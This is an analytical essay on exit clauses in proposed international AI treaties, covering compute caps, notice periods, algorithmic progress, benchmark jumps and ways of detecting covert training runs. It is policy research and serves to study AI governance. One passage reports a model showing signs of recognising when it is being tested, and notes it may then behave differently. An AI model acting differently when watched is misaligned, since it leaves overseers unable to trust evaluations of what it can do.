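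The calculation depends on a high cap. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to training a leading model today. The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations is far lower. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 of them at half that speed would reach the limit in about 23 days. A country could house that many chips in an ordinary existing data centre. Under that cap, the outsider would need almost no building time, and no realistic notice period could be that short. Finke acknowledges that his figure would have to shrink if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build.

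Whether four or 12 months' notice is better depends on whether the parties can stop outsiders from building superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, the parties refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty and may take protective actions against any that try to build it. If those measures work, a party has no outsider to catch up with, and a long notice period does it little harm. If they fail, 12 months' notice holds back the states that comply while the outsider trains its AI. Finke assumes that the parties have no reliable way to prevent or predict an outsider's build-up, and says his estimate might change if they could monitor chips worldwide.

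| Text | Reason required | Notice | Duties before leaving | Position after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events, which the notice must state | 6 months | Keep complying | Free |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None | 3 months, then to the start of the next month | Keep complying | Free |
| MIRI drafts (2025) | Extraordinary events, with no duty to state them | 12 months | Give up or disable AI chips and chip-making equipment | Exposed to protective actions |
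| Finke (2026) | Extraordinary events | 4 months | Keep complying | Free |

### Could a treaty do without an exit clause?

Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because a state outside the agreement could develop advanced AI. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

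Finke bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty had an exit clause. Article XXIII let any power end it on 31 December 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, without a reason. One power's notice ended the treaty for all of them, so after Japan gave notice, nobody was bound beyond 1936. The naval powers had agreed to a fixed term, after which any of them could end the treaty. That supports Finke's five-year limit but not a treaty without an exit.

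His other example of an agreement without such a clause is the UN Charter. Parties to a treaty tend to reach an understanding about leaving even when the text doesn't mention it, and the delegates who wrote the Charter in 1945 did so. They recorded that the UN would not force a member to stay if it felt that exceptional circumstances required it to leave, or if an amendment it had not accepted changed its obligations. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in January 1965 and came back the next year.

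General treaty law would be of little help to a party that wanted to leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke suggests that the rise of a capable outsider might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. That seems unlikely, since the International Court of Justice rejected claims of changed circumstances from Iceland and Hungary. The parties would have foreseen the outsider, because Finke's choice of whether to include an exit clause depends on that possibility, and the outsider's training would not change what a party must do to stay under a compute cap.

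The parties could also be wrong about which countries are capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a state could match today's result in five years with less than half a per cent of the operations. Finke's agreement caps compute but does not restrict research, so a country that the parties had safely ignored when they signed could become capable well before the treaty ended. The parties would then be bound by the cap with no lawful way to leave, in the situation where Finke thinks they need one.

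### What may a party build during notice?

What a party may build during its notice period depends on what the treaty limits. Finke's agreement forbids only training above the cap, so during the four months a departing state could build data centres, buy chips, prepare data and test its training methods on smaller models. It could then start a large training run on the day its withdrawal took effect. The United States prepared in a similar way before it left the ABM and INF treaties. It was building at Fort Greely within weeks of leaving the first, and testing a ground-launched Tomahawk within weeks of leaving the second.

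The other parties could also prepare once they had seen the notice, so an open exit would not disadvantage them as a breakout would. But the departing state would choose the date, so it could order its chips a year early and give notice when they arrived. Finke points out a similar problem with a fixed expiry date, since developers who expected the treaty to lapse would use the last months to prepare. He does not propose any rules for the notice period.

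The MIRI drafts leave a departing state much less room. Its chips stay in monitored facilities until it gives them up, and it must still obey the ban on research that would make AI more capable. It can buy more chips from other parties, with a presumption of approval, but it would have to surrender or disable those too. Chip-making equipment is harder to get, because Article VI of the book's draft requires the agency to assess the risk that the buyer will leave the treaty. A state that had already given notice could hardly pass that test. The draft does not stop it from building power stations and empty data centres, which take time to construct and which it could keep.

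### Can a state that has left still be bound?

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Withdrawal does not undo legal situations that the state's earlier performance created. Under Article 34, a treaty cannot impose obligations on an outside state without that state's consent.

These rules allow duties that outlast membership, provided that the state accepted them while it was a party. For example, the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, covers existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Italy's withdrawal took effect at the start of 2016, and a British oil company still brought a claim against it the following year. An AI treaty could similarly require a state to admit inspectors for a number of years after it leaves.

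The MIRI drafts do not contain such a duty. Article XV requires the state to give up its chips while it is still a party, so Article 70 would not entitle it to get them back. After the state leaves, Article XV does not forbid it to train large models. It contains only a warning that the other parties may take protective actions if the state tries to build superintelligence. They may promise each other not to treat such an attack as aggression, but their promise does not bind the state they attack. That state keeps its rights under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties and prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

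Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a former party. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But the resolution was binding because North Korea belonged to the UN, so its authority did not depend on the NPT. Such a resolution would not work against the United States or China, since each can veto it.

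A more practical gap in Article XV is that a state's withdrawal takes effect even if it has not given up its chips. A government could give notice, refuse to surrender its chips and wait out the year. It would then be outside the treaty with its data centres intact, though it would have breached the treaty before leaving. The draft could close this gap by delaying withdrawal until inspectors certify that the chips are gone. The nuclear prohibition treaty offers a model, because a state that is at war when its 12 months' notice ends stays bound until the war is over. A determined government could ignore the certification requirement too, but it could not claim to have left lawfully.

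### Would strict terms deter countries from joining?

Strict exit terms should have little effect on whether a country that imports its AI chips decides to join. Under Article I of the book's draft, only parties may own or operate large clusters of AI chips. A country that joins and later leaves has to give up its chips, but it will have had several years of access that it would not have had by staying out. The author who expressed little confidence in the withdrawal terms similarly argued that neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing would be attractive once leaders feared superintelligence enough to deny chips to outsiders.

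This argument is much weaker for the United States and China. Both already have the chips, and no coalition could deny chips to either country without the other's help. If they joined, each would be accepting that it would lose its AI industry if it left. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and an American government would be reluctant to commit that lead to a treaty it could not safely leave. Even the test ban, which required no disarmament, needed a withdrawal clause to get through the Senate.

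The rules could also change after countries join. Under the book's draft, the head of the agency can lower the training limit immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, and a majority of the council can make the change last. States that accept rules set by majority vote usually want a way out in case they keep losing, which is why the UN's founders mentioned amendments when they discussed withdrawal. The research version reduces this problem only for the United States and China, since either can veto a change.

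The strongest argument for strict withdrawal terms is that they make commitments believable. If the United States could leave in four months with all its chips, China would have to plan for that from the first day, perhaps by keeping a secret reserve of its own. Finke argues, by contrast, that a treaty that preserves too little sovereignty makes a violation more likely. Both risks are real, and which is greater depends largely on how well the parties can detect hidden chips. Strict terms are safer if detection is good, because a state that wants to leave cannot easily cheat, but they may encourage cheating if detection is poor.

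Article XV would also be of little use to a government with a serious grievance. If a rival gained a dangerous lead, within the treaty's rules or by breaking them, a state that withdrew would have to destroy its own means of responding while the rival kept its chips. Under an ordinary arms control treaty, the state could leave and build the same weapon. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would do better to break the treaty and keep its hardware, since it would face protective actions in either case. If Coats was right that Russia preferred violating the INF Treaty to leaving it, a government in Russia's position would have an even stronger reason under Article XV not to give notice.

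## Would a sudden jump in AI capability justify leaving an AI treaty?

A jump in AI capability much faster than the parties expected could count as an extraordinary event under the standard withdrawal clause, because it would concern the treaty's subject and the departing government would judge the danger for itself. But AI improves so quickly, even without more training compute, that few jumps would look extraordinary. Leaving would often achieve little, because it would probably also free the rival that had pulled ahead from the treaty's limits. Leaving would help most against a state outside the treaty that was training larger models than the treaty allowed its parties to train.

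### From 0.5% to 63% in six months

In March 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all the games. Among leading AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

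OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 on 9 July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Just over half of the rise since March came in the six weeks between the last two scores.

The result surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. With software suited to it, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called the model a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading systems can do.

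### Why a score is weak evidence of danger

The software around a model, known as a harness, determines what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. With that harness Astra scored 99.9%, and it still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none".

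People widely compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, though the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW, which had made the comparison too, corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous. Some of the apparent jump had been available in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed what the same features did for GPT-5.6. ARC Prize responded that its official scores use one standard setup to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

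A capability jump may not involve new training. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness (the software around a model) that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but a government worried about a rival should pay more attention to the higher result, because the rival will run its model with the best software it has.

*'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) takes its title from the words with which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, pointing out that its own games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

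Results on other tests were more mixed. On a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. It did better on long office tasks but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. OpenAI also changed five of its published figures after the launch. It told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model and the software around it.

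A government that cited Astra's score under a withdrawal clause would therefore have shown that AI had improved quickly at unfamiliar puzzles, but it would still have to explain how that endangered its supreme interests. Hacking ability would be more relevant. In November PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A hostile state could use such flaws to break into computers. But only approved security customers can use that model, so a foreign government probably could not repeat the test.

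### What a compute cap leaves free

Under a compute cap, developers can still build more capable models by improving their algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates how much these improvements can achieve by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's small, much newer model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does far better on a standard test of knowledge. It also reports that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

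Researchers measure this progress with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a tenth of the operations to reach a given ability, a training run at the cap has the same effective compute as a run ten times larger with the old method.

Estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient vary widely. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Scher and colleagues cite the same rate. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's post includes the later stages and estimates that the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are averaged. Epoch AI guesses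 tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The table shows the effect that these rates and a middle value of six would have over two years under a fixed cap. The last column starts from the 1,000 H100 chips that could reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 23 days.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability | Growth in effective compute after two years at the cap | H100s needed after two years to match the original model in 23 days |
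|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | about 110 |
| 6-fold | 36 times | about 28 |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 10 |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | less than one |

At tenfold a year, ten chips would be enough to match the original model, too few for the draft's inspectors to monitor.

The 60-fold rate is the least reliable guide to what the leading developers could do under a cap, because it measures how little compute a later developer needs to reach an ability that another model already has. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one. In one early case, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Under a cap, parties could still copy existing models, but none of them would be training much larger ones to copy.

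MIRI's post also estimates its rates by fitting a line to the most efficient models at each level of ability. Epoch AI warns that this approach relies on a handful of data points and has sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

A cap would also slow progress directly, because some new methods work much better at larger scales, which developers could not reach under the cap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. In an experiment that Epoch describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶.

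A compute cap doesn't stop software from improving, so the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also restricts research. Its Article VIII covers research into training on consumer hardware, AI approaches other than machine learning, better chips, and better methods for creating advanced models. The treaty's agency would ban some of this research and monitor the rest.

The restriction has gaps. Epoch AI thinks most software progress may come from better training data, and it is debatable whether choosing better data counts as a better method. A new harness is not a method for creating a model. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips. The draft's notes cite the American law on atomic secrets as a precedent. They also mention a 1979 case in which the US government sued to stop a publication from revealing how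 the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the suit before the Supreme Court could rule.

### A rival jumps ahead within the cap

Suppose countries A and B both obey a compute cap and B's models suddenly become much better. A would struggle to call this extraordinary if the parties had known that software would keep improving. Epoch AI's range implies that effective compute at the cap could grow from fourfold to 2,500-fold in two years, so almost any jump would fall within what experts had called plausible. A would have a stronger case if the parties had recorded their expectations when they signed. For example, if they had written that they expected effective compute to grow tenfold a year, A could easily describe a hundredfold rise in one year as extraordinary.

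If B's company releases the model, anyone can test it, but an unreleased model is much harder to assess because outsiders depend on what the company discloses. In November OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety rules. The newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so even an inspector with full access could underestimate what it can do.

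Leaving would probably not close the gap. If B's methods are four times as efficient as A's, B has four times as much effective compute at the cap. If A leaves, B will probably leave too. If both then use 100 times as much training compute, B is still ahead by a factor of four, and perhaps by more if its methods work better at larger scale. A would gain only if it could use more than four times as much compute as B, or if it learned B's methods. A country with far more chips than its rival could therefore benefit from leaving, but a country with fewer would fall further behind.

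### A state outside the treaty jumps ahead

A jump by a country outside the treaty fits the withdrawal clause better. The parties might well have signed because they thought no outsider could train advanced models. Finke's proposal suggests this, since it would omit the clause if no outsider could. The American note of 2001 shows that a government can cite a third country's technology without accusing the other parties of anything.

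Evidence of a jump in AI capability by an outsider to the treaty would come from chip sales, satellite images of data centres and models the outsider released. Better software would weaken this evidence each year, because the outsider would need fewer chips.

Whether leaving helps depends on how the outsider caught up. If it trained a model above the cap, parties that left could do the same, and their leaving would not free the outsider to do anything new. If it caught up through better software, it might still be using less compute than the cap allows. The parties could then try to match its methods without leaving.

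Leaving the treaty would do little if the outsider's model was dangerous to everyone. Epoch AI notes that, if software progress is fast, novices might be able to train models that help make biological weapons soon after the leading models can do so. Leaving would let the parties train larger models, but that would not stop a novice. They would do better to invest in defences or tighten controls on chips, which they could do without leaving.

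### The withdrawing state's own laboratory jumps ahead

A government might also want to leave because its own researchers had found a powerful new method. The withdrawal clause does not cover a promising discovery, so the government would need to cite a danger instead, as the United States did in 2001.

A government whose laboratory had found a better method could argue that a rival would soon find it too. But the rival would be under the same cap, and a prediction about its research is weak evidence that it "has jeopardized" anything. Only the government and its laboratory would know how good the method was, so nobody else could check the claim. They might not want to demonstrate the method, because that would show rivals what to look for.

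Each discovery would increase a government's incentive to leave the treaty. If a method becomes more efficient with scale, the treaty's cap restricts the government that has it more than others. Leaving would help that government scale up, so withdrawal is most advantageous after this kind of jump, even though the withdrawal clause fits this case least.

The laboratory might instead discover that a run below the cap can produce something dangerous. That would be a good reason to lower the cap and tell the other parties at once.

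### Notice periods and the speed of progress

Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, doubles every four months. If AI could complete eight-hour tasks when a party gave notice of withdrawal, it could complete 16-hour tasks four months later, 23-hour tasks after six months and 64-hour tasks after a year.

That growth rate depends on developers continuing to use more compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute in AI development and half from better software. If that is right, and a cap stopped all the progress that comes from more compute, the doubling time would be about eight months.

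| Notice period | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke) | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months (ABM Treaty) | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months (MIRI drafts) | 8 times | 2.8 times |

The slower rate is a rough estimate. A cap on each training run would not stop all the progress that comes from compute, because developers could still use more compute for experiments and for running their models. But software would improve more slowly if the best ideas needed large runs, and an effective ban on research would slow it further.

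The faster column applies to a party facing an outsider, because the cap does not slow the outsider. Under a 12-month notice period, the outsider's AI could become eight times better on this measure before the party was free to respond. Finke considers a four-month notice period fairly short but not unusual, since it falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

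But even four months would have been slow in 2026, when the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in eight weeks. A party that gave notice because of such a jump would be reacting after it was over. In the naval case of 1938, the three-month wait mattered little because a battleship took years to build, but AI can change more during the notice period than it did in the months before notice was given.

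Leaving could also cause a bigger jump than the one that prompted it. Suppose software improves tenfold a year for two years under a compute cap, so that a training run at the cap has 100 times the effective compute it had at signing. A state that then left and used 100 times the capped compute would have 10,000 times the effective compute of a capped run at signing. Without the treaty, developers would have reached that level in several steps, with a chance to study each model before training the next.

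### Alternatives to leaving

The parties could write capability thresholds into the treaty, so that a model's abilities trigger duties such as pausing its training or admitting inspectors. Finke suggests thresholds for AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a specified level. Such thresholds would target the danger itself rather than compute, which is only a proxy for it. But he concedes that nobody has defined these levels well enough to prevent developers from gaming them, and that governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

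Article IV of the book's draft contains a loose threshold of this kind. Developers would report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and the agency could pause a run or a whole class of runs if it saw worrying abilities. Developers cannot game inspectors' judgement as easily as a fixed score, but relying on that judgement gives the agency a great deal of power. The rule also covers only runs that developers declare.

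A fixed test score would soon stop separating unusual models from ordinary ones. If the parties had set their threshold for withdrawal at 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 would have stayed below it in July with the standard harness and passed it with Nvidia's. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, though its list evidently includes results from companies' own harnesses, since it gives GPT-6's score as 99.95%.

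An automatic review would require the parties to meet on a fixed date or after a specified event. Older treaties set their reviews years apart, which would be too slow for AI, so the parties might meet every six months. A review would let them consider several kinds of evidence and correct a misleading score before anyone acted on it. But the party that was ahead could refuse any change, so the rules would need to specify what happens if talks fail, such as a temporary reduction of the cap.

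If AI capability jumps without anyone exceeding the treaty's compute cap, the most direct response is to lower the cap, because unlike withdrawal this also restrains the rival. But if software improved tenfold a year, the parties would have to cut the cap tenfold every year to keep effective compute constant. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in two years. The book's draft treaty leaves runs below that level unsupervised, and ten H100s could finish one in about 23 days. Starting with a cap 100 times higher would give the parties two more years.

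A lower cap would not affect existing models or the harnesses around them, and the rival would keep its better methods. Still, the lower cap would slow the race without ending the treaty, and the parties could raise it again if the alarm proved false. A withdrawal would be harder to reverse, because a state that had trained a more powerful model outside the treaty would still have that model after rejoining.

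### Should leaving be easy?

Finke argues that an AI treaty should be easy to leave because governments will probably change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. A government may see AI very differently two years after signing. If it then cheated because it could not leave lawfully, its secret training would be more dangerous than training that everyone knew about. An easy exit also makes signing less risky, given that nobody knows whether AI software improves twofold or fiftyfold a year.

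The argument against allowing withdrawal is that a government could almost always cite a recent jump. The lead in AI "changed hands again this week", PYMNTS reported in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index. If being overtaken counted as an extraordinary event, any government that wanted to leave the treaty could do so.

Finke rates clauses based on extraordinary events low on accuracy (how well they track the real risk) and verifiability, but high on preserving sovereignty. He ranks accuracy above sovereignty, yet recommends such a clause because of the danger from outsiders. That reason supports a narrower clause than the one he proposes. The parties could allow a quick exit if an outsider trained a model above the cap, but require a review and an attempt to change the cap before any party left because of another party's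 progress under the cap.

Such a clause would be less flexible, and a determined government could still leave and accept the blame. The clause would also fail if the parties misjudged what an outsider could do below the cap. But it would let a government leave after the kind of jump where leaving helps most, and it would make a government wait before acting on a disputed test score.

If the treaty capped compute and also successfully banned research into better algorithms, progress under it would be slow, and a sudden jump by one party would suggest that it had broken the rules. The other parties could then allege a material breach instead of arguing about whether the jump was extraordinary, though they would first have to rule out a lawful cause, such as a better harness.

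## How would an exit clause work when secret AI training is suspected or found?

A government that suspected a rival of secretly training a model would have good reason to send inspectors long before it had good reason to leave the treaty. When cheating is rare, most alarms are false, and even if the alarm is true, leaving may free the cheating state from its obligations too. But if the government waits for proof, the rival may finish training first, and during a long notice period only the victim would be keeping to the compute cap. Several proposals try to avoid this by letting the parties act against a suspect, or raise their own limits, while the treaty stays in force.

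### What could reveal a covert training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. It divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

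Chip records are probably the best place to start an investigation. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so an agency could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. But a gap in the records shows only that chips are missing, and some of those will be broken or badly catalogued.

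According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but do much worse with smaller ones. That figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be hard to hide.

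Electricity records are more likely to produce false alarms. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals can look similar. The agency would also need the power company's cooperation, which a cheating government could prevent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and most of these need years of research before anyone could rely on them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could use these soon, but the paper calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal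 they are. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its first Gemini models. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret, but AI may reduce the number of people needed.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The model is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher is less hopeful about lie detectors, because scientists have not shown that they work reliably. He also expects banned research to be harder to detect than banned training, since about half of the new methods behind two leading models were developed using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

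National intelligence does not need the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national governments. But other states cannot easily check secret evidence, and in the INF dispute the NATO allies took years to endorse the American accusation.

Inspectors can settle some doubts by visiting a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse. Scher points out that no party has ever used this right. Governments may hesitate to make an accusation that could prove wrong or invite one in return.

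MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) judges it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a large illegal training operation secret, given an initial count of chips, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident, partly because they concentrate on what investigators can detect from outside. MIRI may be right about large operations that need many staff, although it is judging the enforcement of its own proposed treaty. But a government deciding whether to leave also needs to know how soon an illegal operation would be discovered. Ten thousand H100s could reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's drafts in less than three days, so inspectors might not arrive until after the model was finished.

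### What does an alarm prove?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a covert training programme. The government's detection method raises an alarm in 80% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be cheating in 50 and innocent in 950, so the method would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is therefore 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

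If a second method, equally good and fully independent of the first, also raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would rise to about 77%, because the method would flag 32 of the 40 real cases and about 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones. A third independent alarm would raise it to about 96%.

The second alarm is much weaker evidence if it has the same origin as the first. Two intelligence agencies might rely on the same informant, or an analyst might see a secret data centre in a satellite image because a colleague had told her to look for one. Suppose that, after a first alarm, the second follows in 90% of real cases and 50% of innocent ones. The chance of cheating after two alarms would then be only 43%. Governments would need to check where each report came from before counting it as new evidence.

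The conclusion also depends on how likely the government thought cheating was before the alarm. One alarm would raise an estimate of 1% to about 7%, and an estimate of 20% to 67%. There is no good basis for choosing between these starting estimates, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk from secret AI projects as an open research question. Two honest governments could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether it justified leaving.

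An alarm about a particular building is even weaker evidence than an alarm about a country. Suppose an agency uses the same method to screen 300 large sites in one country, one of which hides an illegal training run. The agency should expect about 30 false alarms and at most one true one, so each flagged site has less than a 3% chance of hiding the run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* normally allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would need other evidence to choose among the flagged sites.

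### How sure should a government be before it acts?

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the harm it does if the suspect is innocent (*C*) and the harm of not responding if the suspect is guilty (*B*). It is worthwhile if the probability of cheating is higher than *C* / (*B* + *C*). The table applies this rule to three responses. The ratios are invented, but their order is reasonable, because an inspection reveals some of an innocent country's secrets and embarrasses it, whereas an exit could destroy the treaty.

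| Response | C : B | Probability needed | Independent alarms needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 : 10 | 9% | One (30%) |
| Matching departures from the cap, limited and temporary | 2 : 1 | 67% | Two (77%) |
| Exit | 20 : 1 | 95% | Three (96%) |

A low standard for exit would also make the treaty easy to leave on a pretext. An innocent state that faced the example's test four times a year would trigger at least one false alarm in about one year out of three. If a single alarm were enough to justify withdrawal, a party that wanted to leave would usually have an excuse within a few years.

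Yudkowsky and Soares would object that failing to catch real cheating could kill everyone, so governments should act on much weaker evidence. That is a good argument for inspecting early and stopping the suspect's project, but a poor one for leaving the treaty, because they think a second country racing to build superintelligence makes the danger worse. A government that mainly feared domination by its rival would see more value in leaving, since it could then build a comparable model. People therefore disagree about how easy exit should be partly because they disagree about whether the danger comes from the rival or from the technology.

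The standard withdrawal clause lets each party decide for itself whether it has grounds to leave, so a treaty with that clause could not hold a government to a 95% threshold. But the treaty could set a shorter notice period for withdrawals backed by good evidence. For example, a party might have to wait 12 months if it left on its own judgement, but only 30 days if the treaty's agency had confirmed a violation.

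### Why leaving may help the cheat

Suppose A and B are the only parties to a treaty, and A has registered a million AI chips with the treaty's agency and hidden another 10,000. If B discovers the hidden chips and leaves, the treaty ends. A can then train on its registered chips too, which gives it about 100 times as many chips for large models as it had while cheating. In a treaty with more parties, A would still be legally bound to the others, though a government that had already cheated might not care.

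Leaving also ends controls that would have weakened A over time. MIRI argues in a post that the AI chip stocks of countries outside its proposed agreement would shrink, because chips wear out and become obsolete and the parties would control the supply of new ones. The same should apply to a secret stock, but once the treaty ends, A can buy replacements openly.

A long notice period makes matters worse for B. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations a day. If A kept them running through a 12-month notice period, it could do almost 160 times the work that the MIRI drafts allow in a single training run, while B could not train even one model above that cap. Even during the four months that Finke recommends, A could do more than 50 times the work allowed in a single run. The MIRI drafts would also make B give up its own large chip clusters before it left.

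B's position is less bad than these figures suggest if it has many registered chips of its own. With 100,000 chips, it could do as much computing in about 37 days as A had done in a year, although preparing a large training run also takes time. Battleships took years to build, but B could make up lost computing quickly once it was free to start. B therefore has time for a few weeks of investigation, unless A's secret model is already powerful enough to attack B or speed up A's research.

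MIRI writes that if governments doubt anyone can stop a secret AI project, states with their own computing hardware "may abandon compliance with the agreement and join the race instead". A treaty that could reliably stop secret projects would give its parties much less reason to leave.

### Pause orders and protective actions

The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to stop the suspect's project while keeping the treaty binding on everyone else. A government that discovers an above-cap training run in its territory must report and halt it, and needs the agency's approval to resume. If the agency cannot tell what a registered cluster of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest a stronger emergency measure that would let inspectors demand that a suspect turn off some or all of its registered clusters during an investigation.

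Pause orders work only on data centres that the agency knows about. A precautionary pause would prove that the suspect was not using its registered chips, but would not affect hidden ones, and it could cost an innocent country a great deal of money. A targeted pause is easier to justify after inspectors have reached a suspicious site.

Article XII of the draft allows protective actions, including sabotage and military strikes, against hidden projects. A party should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may skip them in an emergency. It must publish a statement of its targets and when it will stop, and it must stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the illegal work has ended. The agency's council reviews each action.

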